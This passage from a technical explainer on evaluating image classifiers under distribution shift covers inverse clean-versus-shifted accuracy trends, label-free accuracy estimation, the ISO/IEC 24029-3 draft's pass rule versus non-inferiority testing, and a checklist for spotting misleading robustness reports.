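| Trained on ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| CLIP models trained on LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION by others | +22.59 | +1.30 |
| CLIP models trained on LAION, then adapted with WiSE-FT | +8.29 | +4.68 |

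The values in the first two rows are near zero partly because those models were among those used to fit the plane. The OpenCLIP models were not, so their fall from 22.59 to 1.30 is stronger evidence. But the 1.30 is an average that includes +7.5 on ImageNet-R and −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch, so the plane does not predict every result well. WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after further training on ImageNet, kept an advantage of 10.2 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues draw no conclusion from this, because it is unclear what such a model's training distribution is.

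They conclude that CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers after adjusting for both clean accuracies. This fits the earlier finding that training data matter, but the adjustment doesn't change how accurately CLIP classifies drawings. LAION contains renditions, so a test set drawn from it may include some of the images that count as changed for an ImageNet model. Adjusting for accuracy on that set removes some of the benefit CLIP gets from training on such images. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether CLIP's training method adds robustness beyond its data, but someone who needs drawings classified should compare the models' accuracy on drawings.

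The method requires knowing each model's training data, which many developers keep private. Shi and colleagues don't intend it to replace the single clean set for models that share the same training data, because the two methods can rank such models differently. Among their LAION models, the two methods' rankings on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.49, so a model that looked relatively robust by one method tended to look fragile by the other.

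## When clean accuracy misleads about changed inputs

The fitted lines in the previous section all slope upwards, so models that are more accurate on clean inputs tend to be more accurate on changed ones. This relationship can reverse if networks rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the clean data but not in the changed data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on pasture and camels on desert sand. A network can raise its clean accuracy by learning the backgrounds, but it may then mistake a camel on grass for a cow.

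Suppose three networks use the background to different degrees. Networks A, B and C get 88, 93 and 98 per cent right when an animal has its usual background, and 80, 60 and 40 per cent right when it doesn't. Their overall accuracy depends on how common the usual backgrounds are:

| Animals with the usual background | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (clean set) | 87.6% | 91.4% | 95.1% |
| 90% | 87.2% | 89.7% | 92.2% |
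| 80% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 76.5% | 69.0% |

C leads A by 7.5 points on the clean set but trails it by 15 points when half the backgrounds are unusual. A overtakes C only when fewer than 80 per cent of the backgrounds are usual. C would therefore still lead on a set made up entirely of new photographs if 90 per cent of them had usual backgrounds.

### Inverse relations on real data

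Researchers long thought such reversals were rare outside artificial examples, and a large study by Wenzel and colleagues found none. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for them in Camelyon17, where networks detect tumours in tissue images and the changed images come from another hospital. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds and for 1 to 10 passes through the data, which produced 1,000 models. To cover a wider range of behaviour, they also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushed the layers in each set to rely on different features.

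The 1,000 ordinary models varied little in clean accuracy, but in nearly all ten groups, those with higher clean accuracy tended to do worse on the other hospital's images. The pattern was obvious among the more varied models. Their accuracy on clean and changed images rose together up to a point, after which gains on clean images came with losses on changed ones. Andreassen and colleagues saw a milder effect during further training, where effective robustness declined but accuracy on changed images kept rising.

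Teney and colleagues also made the pattern disappear by plotting only the ordinary models with ten passes of training and putting all ten groups in one plot. The points then formed a vertical band like one that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Differences between the ten original networks hid the smaller trend within each group, and fixing the length of training removed most of that trend.

Choosing models by clean accuracy has a similar effect. Many studies keep only the version of each network that scores best on clean data. In the animal example, this would keep C and discard A, the best network when half the backgrounds are unusual. The remaining models then have almost the same clean accuracy, which hides any relation, positive or negative, with accuracy on changed inputs. Teney and colleagues cite a study that reported no correlation between accuracy on clean and changed inputs when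 all its methods scored 98 to 99 per cent on clean data.

They count four of five further datasets as showing an inverse relation, but its strength varies. The trade-off was clear for a network that sorted research abstracts into 172 categories and was tested on papers from another period. It was also clear for Waterbirds, but that dataset combines birds and backgrounds artificially. For yearbook portraits the relation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. The trade-off can also be avoided. On Camelyon17, methods that use extra knowledge about the task beat both the highest accuracy on clean inputs and the highest on changed inputs in the experiment.

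### Label noise and irrelevant features

Wrong labels in the training data can make accuracy on changed inputs fall as clean accuracy rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) first showed this in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, using coloured handwritten digits. The networks had to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and the colour partly predicted the label. Sanyal and colleagues flipped some training labels at random and trained each network until it fitted every label. They tested the networks on digits with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. With little label noise, accuracy on these changed digits rose with clean accuracy, but with more noise it fell as clean accuracy rose.

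They repeated the experiment with over 400 networks that classified satellite images, using training data in which the region partly predicted the label.

| Training labels | Network fits every training label | Relation between clean and changed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker |

The label of a mislabelled example conflicts with the features that identify its true class, so a network can fit the example only by using other features. Sanyal and colleagues use the term "nuisance features" for features that are irrelevant to the task. A network that memorises wrong labels gives weight to these features. This may do little harm on clean data, but the small effects add up when a change to the input moves many of the features in a harmful direction.

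For example, suppose a linear classifier outputs "yes" when a weighted sum is above zero, and an input correctly gets a sum of 2. Each nuisance feature has a weight of 0.1, and the change moves it by an average of 0.5 in the harmful direction, which lowers the sum by an average of 0.05. With 20 such features, the average sum falls to 1, which still gives the right answer, but with 100 it falls to −3. If the movements are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a wrong answer with 100 features is at least 98.9 per cent, by the theorem in the paper.

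More training data can raise clean accuracy while lowering accuracy on changed inputs. This happened in a simulation with noisy labels and 300 features, only one of them informative. Larger training sets contained more mislabelled examples, so the classifier used more nuisance features. The positive relation between clean and changed accuracy gradually returned as the direction of the change became less aligned against the classifier's weights.

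Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a shortcut without label noise is not enough to reverse the trend. That was true of their two datasets, but not in general. The trend reversed in the animal example, which has no wrong labels, and in the experiments of Teney and colleagues, who added none. The satellite experiment used a noise rate of 50 per cent, far higher than one would expect in a carefully labelled dataset. Its most useful result is that the trend stayed positive when training stopped before the network had memorised every label.

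### Changed sets that leave shortcuts intact

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that flawed test sets produce the rising line sometimes taken as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. They derive conditions under which a change reveals reliance on shortcuts, and show that the rising line disappears when these conditions hold. According to a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the shortcut's relation to the label must reverse or become weak enough. The changed set with 90 per cent usual backgrounds fails this condition because the backgrounds still help predict the label.

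Salaudeen and colleagues found that on most of the leading changed sets they examined, models with higher clean accuracy still tend to score higher, so they consider these sets unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts. To build better sets, they suggest looking for events that alter the data naturally, such as a pandemic. An outbreak might change which patients a hospital X-rays, and so break a link between scanner type and diagnosis.

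But a rising line doesn't prove that the models rely on a shortcut that the test set leaves intact, because the line would also rise if none of them used a shortcut. A test set that leaves a shortcut intact can still be right for another purpose. For example, a hospital that wants to know a network's accuracy on next year's scans needs a representative sample of those scans, whether or not the shortcut still works in them.

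### OODSelect and the risk of finding patterns by chance

A changed set can contain both examples on which better models gain and examples on which they lose. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a search method called OODSelect to find the second kind:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure their clean accuracy.
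2. Record whether each model is right on each changed example.
3. Choose a subset size, and search for the subset of that size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with clean accuracy across models.
4. Check the correlation on models that the search did not use.

There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step. Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation below −0.3 as an inverse relation, and the table shows the largest subsets that met this threshold.

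| Changed set | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
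| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000.

A search like this can find a reversed trend in pure noise. Suppose 1,000 models classify 2,000 images, and their answers are unrelated to their clean accuracy. Correctness on each image will still correlate slightly with clean accuracy by chance. If the search picks the 1,000 images whose correlations happen to be negative, accuracy on that subset will have a correlation of about −0.6 with clean accuracy, because the small negative correlations add up.

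The most important safeguard is testing the subset on models that weren't used to find it, because a correlation that arose by chance would return to about zero. Salaudeen and colleagues used separate models for the search, for tuning and for the final test. They also found that randomly chosen subsets kept a strong positive correlation, so a smaller test set does not cause the reversal. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models misclassified most often, so difficulty alone doesn't cause it either.

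Given these checks, the larger reversals are unlikely to be due to chance, at least for these images and this kind of model. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because many of the models are related. With 300 independent test models, a correlation of −0.60 would have an interval from about −0.67 to −0.52. If the models were so similar that they gave only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval would be about −0.79 to −0.31, which still excludes zero.

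The split separates models but not images, so the 77 per cent describes this collection of X-rays and may not apply to another. Using the result elsewhere requires a rule that identifies such images without the models' answers. The selected images differed from the rest in ways that may help define one. In the wildlife set, they included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out tended to show centred bobcats in daylight. A group of conditions labelled "Pleural Other" appeared in 68 per cent of the selected X-rays and 61 per cent of the full set, which implies about 38 per cent of those left out. The share of X-rays without a finding barely differed, so a different class mix does not explain the reversal.

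Wrong labels in the changed set could cause a reversal that repeats in new models. In a task with two classes, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would score 10 per cent on randomly mislabelled images, while one that is right 70 per cent of the time would score 30 per cent. The near-zero correlation for the most misclassified examples counts against wrong labels as the main cause, but having experts relabel a sample of the selected images would test this more directly.

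The correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy falls. For each extra point of clean accuracy, accuracy might fall by 0.1 points on the selected 77 per cent of X-rays and rise by 2.5 points on the rest. Accuracy on the full set would then rise by about 0.5 points, so the model with higher clean accuracy would still make fewer mistakes overall. OODSelect is therefore good evidence that accuracy can fall on some inputs while the average rises, but a hospital would need to know the size of those falls to choose between two models.

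### What the line is still useful for

For many changes, including most of those in the previous section, accuracy on changed inputs does rise with clean accuracy, and models fall very close to a line. Choosing the model with the highest clean accuracy is then sensible, and the line is a good baseline for effective robustness. For Camelyon17, however, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports an R-squared of only 0.263, so a model's distance from the line is weak evidence of whether the model is unusual.

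Teney and colleagues expect the line to hold for mild changes and to fail as changes grow stronger and more features become misleading. They say it is hard to estimate how often it fails. A team can check its own case by labelling a sample of changed inputs and scoring several models on it, including versions from earlier in training with lower clean accuracy. It should plot each training run separately.

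### Estimating changed accuracy without labels

Changed inputs are often easier to collect than to label. Baek and colleagues estimated the line relating clean and changed accuracy from unlabelled inputs by measuring agreement, the share of inputs to which two networks give the same answer, right or wrong. When clean and changed accuracy lie on a line, clean and changed agreement usually do too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. For one set of satellite images, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. This pattern has been observed but not proved, and the two lines did not match for other types of model, such as random forests.

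The simplest version of the method has four steps:

1. Measure the agreement of every pair of networks on clean and on changed inputs.
2. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line that predicts changed agreement from clean agreement.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the estimate is unreliable.
4. Convert a network's clean accuracy to a probit, apply the line and convert the result back.

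Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 85 per cent of clean inputs and 73.7 per cent of changed ones, and another pair agrees on 70 per cent of clean inputs and 56.8 per cent of changed ones. On a probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3. A network with 90 per cent clean accuracy has a probit of 1.28, so its predicted probit on changed inputs is 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.85, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 80 per cent. In practice, one would use many more pairs, because any two points lie exactly on a line.

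A second version also uses how far each pair lies from the line. For every pair, it estimates the average of the two networks' changed accuracies, in probits, as

changed agreement + slope × (average clean accuracy − clean agreement).

Each pair gives one equation with two unknown accuracies. Three networks form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three.

This version's average error was between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points on seven of the eight changed sets where the line held, and 3.9 on the eighth. On Camelyon17 and a set of wildlife photographs, where the line did not hold, the error was about 5 points. A team with only one network can use copies saved during its training, which gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests.

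The method fails when networks share a shortcut, because they then agree on wrong answers. In an extreme version of the animal example, every network classifies by background alone. If the share of usual backgrounds falls from 95 to 10 per cent, so does accuracy, but agreement stays at 100 per cent. No method can rule this out from unlabelled inputs alone, because the same photographs and network answers could occur with different true labels.

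### ODP-Bench

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten label-free methods on 29 changed sets, using 1,444 trained models. They scored each method on how well it ranked the models by accuracy on the changed sets, from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for an exactly reversed one. The table gives results for three of the better methods overall. Thresholded confidence counts the predictions whose confidence exceeds a limit learned from clean data. COTT compares the predicted labels on changed inputs with the mix of true labels in the clean data.

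| Changed set | Agreement | Thresholded confidence | COTT | Methods above 0.7 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Faces of blond men (CelebA) | 0.16 | 0.39 | −0.83 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.85 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used to test them. One would expect the negative result for agreement on Camelyon17 when accuracy on changed inputs falls as clean accuracy rises. In the animal example, a method that assumes the two rise together ranks C first and A last, the reverse of their true order when half the backgrounds are unusual.

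In CelebA, networks can be confident and wrong. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, so networks often classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. The test set also contains only blond men, which is enough to mislead COTT because the method compares a network's predictions with the mix of labels in the clean set. If a fifth of the people in the clean set are blond, COTT underestimates the accuracy of a perfect network, which labels every man in the test set blond. A network that labels only a fifth of these men blond appears accurate because its predictions match the clean mix.

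Yu and colleagues checked whether testing on a single subgroup was the problem. They applied five methods separately to each class in a set of drawings and photographs with no strong shortcut, and the average ranking scores stayed between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their view that shortcuts play a key part in the failures. The individual scores for CelebA and CheXpert are less certain because each comes from only 30 models, made up of six combinations of network design and pretraining with five random seeds each.

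A good ranking doesn't guarantee a good estimate, since a method that always overestimates accuracy by 20 points still ranks the models perfectly. Labelling even a small random sample of the changed inputs is safer. With 200 labels, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, whether or not clean accuracy and accuracy on the changed inputs are linearly related.

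## Reporting a result and checking someone else's

People who buy or approve a network rarely test it themselves. They have to judge from a report whether the loss in performance is small enough and whether they can trust the measurement. A standard can help with the first judgement by requiring developers to set a limit in advance. The second depends mostly on knowing how such reports go wrong.

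### What the ISO/IEC draft requires

ISO/IEC 24029-3, called the draft of Part 3 in earlier sections, sets out how to assess robustness with statistical methods. The text is dated 8 December 2025. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO's stage record as reproduced by Serbia's standards institute. ISO still listed it as under development in June, so the requirements may change.

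Before development starts, the organisation has to write down its robustness goals and metrics, and set and justify a threshold for each property. If it can't set a threshold that early, it must do so during design, after measuring the network's baseline performance. It then tests the input changes alone and in combination, and compares the results for each part of the domain of use with that part's own threshold. It must justify any division of the test data, because a convenient division could hide a failure. It also has to explain why it chose its datasets and how it selected, generated or altered the examples, including any programs it used.

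Developers often round a network's internal numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and the draft recommends checking that the rounded version still meets the thresholds. Once the network is in use, the organisation must collect representative new data and test the network on it against the same thresholds, at intervals that depend on the risk.

The draft contains no numerical thresholds, so organisations derive their own from the task, the context and accepted good practice. The new edition of the separate ISO/IEC document on metrics will cover regression, but it was still in development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

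### Testing the pass rule

The draft counts a network as robust to a change if the measured drop is below the threshold, and it doesn't require a confidence interval. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs of images, the drop was 4.0 points and the interval ran from 2.3 to 5.7. With a threshold of 5 points, this network passes, although the data are compatible with a true drop of 5.5 points, which should fail.

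Non-inferiority testing is stricter. It comes from medical trials, where researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. The evaluator starts by assuming that the true drop is at least as large as the threshold, and passes the network only if the data rule this out. In practice, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval has to lie below the threshold. The network above does not pass, because the upper end of its interval is 5.7 points and the threshold is 5. But most of the interval lies below the threshold, so the data don't prove a drop above 5 points either, and a report should call the result undecided.

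The table shows roughly how often a network would pass under each rule if the threshold were 5 points and 8 per cent of pairs were discordant.

| Pairs | True drop 6, draft's rule | True drop 6, non-inferiority | True drop 4, draft's rule | True drop 4, non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28% | 1% | 71% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 12% | under 1% | 86% | 21% |
| 4,000 | 1% | under 1% | 99% | 61% |

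Under the draft's rule, a developer whose network has a true drop of 6 points does best with a small test, because luck plays a larger part. Non-inferiority removes this incentive, but good networks will often fail to pass unless the test is large. With v as the variance across pairs, passing 80 per cent of the time takes

n = 7.85 × v / (threshold − true drop)².

For a threshold of 5 points, the test needs about 690 pairs if the true drop is 2 points, 6,150 if it is 4 and 24,500 if it is 4.5. Some evaluators accept a 5 per cent risk of passing a network exactly at the threshold instead of 2.5 per cent, which reduces the number of pairs by about a fifth. A developer who expects a drop close to the threshold may find it cheaper to improve the network than to enlarge the test.

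A limit on the drop in accuracy also needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy. Suppose a network scores 90 per cent on clean images and 84 per cent on noisy ones, and this 6-point drop exceeds the limit. If an update lowers the clean score to 87 per cent and leaves the noisy score unchanged, the drop shrinks to 3 points and the network may pass, even though it has become less accurate.

### Are the European standards too vague?

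The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A system that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. Tamponi and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers had too little guidance, because the Act calls for an "appropriate level" of robustness without specifying metrics or thresholds, and the existing and planned standards were too general to supply them. Developers could then interpret the requirement as they liked and comply only superficially.

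Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney-cancer detector against six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. In the other, a network trained on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen was tested on X-rays from the United States. Both studies measured the area under the ROC curve before and after the change, but neither test would have revealed the weakness that the other was designed to find. Tamponi and colleagues therefore want general standards to link to specific ones for each field, supported by a collection of recommended tests that can grow as methods improve.

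They wrote before the December text of the ISO/IEC draft, and called the planned Part 3 promising but its details uncertain. The draft addresses part of their criticism by requiring organisations that follow it to commit to a metric and a threshold and defend both. It still doesn't set the values, which is hard to avoid in a general standard because a loss of 5 points may be harmless in a film recommender and unacceptable in a pedestrian detector. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, count random behaviour and dependence on data among the features that make AI unusually hard to standardise. But a requirement to report an interval would suit every field, so the variety of applications isn't a good reason to leave it out of the pass rule.

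The European standards are also late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the responsible standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They then adopted exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). By October 2026, one harmonised standard on quality management had appeared. On its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on the part about robustness. The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

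A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends documenting the metrics, the thresholds and how to interpret them. One of its examples is a system that detects false complaints. To test it, the evaluator takes equal numbers of true and false complaints and replaces 5 per cent of the words at random with words from a general Spanish list. Somebody should also read a sample of the altered complaints, because replacing one word can change what a complaint alleges.

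### Numbers that cannot be interpreted

A score on changed inputs, such as "87 per cent accurate in fog", doesn't show how much the fog reduced accuracy unless it is reported with a clean score. The clean score should cover the same classes and, where possible, the same images.

Confusing per cent with percentage points is harder to spot. A "10 per cent drop" from a clean accuracy of 40 per cent could leave 36 per cent or 30 per cent. Readers should be suspicious of any percentage loss reported without the two scores. Reporting both scores and their difference in percentage points removes the ambiguity.

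A mean corruption error is meaningless unless the report identifies the exact trained version of the reference model. The report should also list that model's error rate for each corruption, so that readers can convert the ratios back into error rates.

An average can hide a large drop on a single corruption. A mean drop of 4 points over 15 corruptions might be 4 points on each, or 60 points on one and nothing on the other 14. An average with no table behind it is therefore a warning sign. Publishing the score for every corruption, severity and group lets readers see where the drops occur.

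### Results that look better than they are

Training a network on the same corruptions used to test it can make it look robust to change in general. Two signs of this are uneven drops in performance on similar corruptions and a report that doesn't describe the training data. Training on noise that users will encounter is fine, but the developer should disclose it and also test on some corruptions that weren't in the training data.

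A team can also tune a network to the changed test set without training on it. Suppose it saves 20 versions of a network during training, all with a true accuracy of 90 per cent on clean images and 86 per cent on noisy ones, and reports the version that does best on 1,000 noisy images. If the versions' results on these images have a correlation of 0.6, the reported version will score about 1.3 points above its true accuracy on average, so the drop from clean to noisy images will look like 2.7 points instead of 4.0. If the team gives a rival method only one attempt, the comparison will favour its own method by about 1.3 points on average.

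If a report names a "best" model or checkpoint without saying which data were used to choose it, the model may have been chosen on the test set, which biases the result. Choosing on clean data avoids this bias but can discard the most robust version, as Teney and colleagues' experiments showed. A better approach is to choose on separate changed data and use the final test set only once. For a natural shift such as a change of hospital, the team could choose the model using data from one new hospital and report its result on data from another.

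Selective reporting produces a similar bias. Suppose two networks are equally robust, and the measured difference between them on each of 15 corruptions has a standard error of 1.2 points. If the errors are independent and the developer of one network reports only the five corruptions most favourable to it, that network will seem about 1.2 points better on average. Readers can look for missing tests, such as results for only 12 of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, or for a single severity with no reason given. The best protection is a dated test plan, published with the results of every test in it. If the team excludes a test, it should explain why and still give the score.

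### Many tests

With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level and no true effect in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Tests on the same images usually aren't independent, which changes that probability, but the expected number of false alarms is still one. A reader should count the tests in a report, including those in appendices, before taking one significant result seriously.

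The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a p-value has to be at most 0.0025. It is valid however the tests depend on each other. Holm's method gives the same protection and can detect more effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects, which is a weaker guarantee. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/20, and counts the k smallest as significant.

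Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.0026, 0.004 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. One effect is significant with the Bonferroni correction, two with Holm, three with Benjamini-Hochberg and four without correction.

In the TEMPER experiment on emotional wording, Dokme and colleagues tested 14 models on two tests each. GPT-4o-mini's score on GSM8K dropped by 2.2 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 4.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. This drop isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.0018 for 28 comparisons. But the general finding still holds, because the intervals excluded zero in 25 of the 28 comparisons and chance alone would produce only one or two.

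Non-inferiority tests need no such correction if the network has to pass all of them, because a network that should fail one test can't make up for it by passing others. But a good network is then more likely to fail overall. If it has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of 15 independent tests, it has only a 21 per cent chance of passing all 15. Raising the chance of passing all 15 to 80 per cent takes about 2.2 times as many pairs per test as giving a single test 80 per cent power.

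### One result, reported badly and well

An invented company has built a network that sorts waste into six classes from photographs. Its brochure contains this report:

> The network is robust to real-world conditions. Its accuracy falls by only 2.3%, about half as much as a ResNet-50's.

A better report of the same test would read:

> The team tested one trained network on 4,000 photographs of different items from one sorting plant. A program made three altered versions of each photograph: one with a blur 4 pixels wide, one at half the brightness, and one with both changes. Before the test, the team set a limit of 5 points for each drop, because the plant's staff can re-sort that many extra items. A drop passed only if its whole 95 per cent interval lay below the limit.

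| Change | Accuracy | Answers broken | Answers repaired | Drop (points) | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Blur | 89.5% | 180 | 80 | 2.5 | 1.7 to 3.3 | Pass |
| Dim light | 90.2% | 150 | 78 | 1.8 | 1.1 to 2.5 | Pass |
| Both | 87.6% | 300 | 124 | 4.4 | 3.4 to 5.4 | Undecided |

> Training included blur up to 2 pixels wide but no dimming. The team chose this version of the network using 1,000 other photographs. Networks from four more training runs lost between 2.1 and 3.0 points under blur. A ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs and published with this report, scored 90.1 per cent on clean images, 86.0 with blur, 86.2 in dim light and 82.9 with both. It lost 1.6 points more under blur than the chosen network did (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 2.6). The team has not tested photographs from other plants.

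The brochure's 2.3 per cent is a relative drop. The average of 2.5 and 1.8 points is 2.15 points, which is 2.3 per cent of 92.0. That average leaves out the combination of blur and dim light, the only test the network didn't pass. If the true drop on that test is 4.4 points, the team would need about 22,700 photographs for an 80 per cent chance of passing it.

### A checklist

1. Does the report give clean and changed scores for the same classes, and the drop in percentage points?
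2. Does it explain where the changed inputs came from and whether people checked their labels?
3. How many independent examples are there, and how many answers did the change break and repair?
4. Did the team fix the metric and threshold before the test, and does the whole interval lie below the threshold?
5. Are there separate results for each change, severity and group, and for likely combinations?
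6. Could a reader obtain the exact reference model?
7. Which alterations did the training include, and which data did the team use to choose the final version?
8. How many tests did the team run, did it report them all, and did it correct for their number?
9. Does the claim go beyond the conditions in the test?
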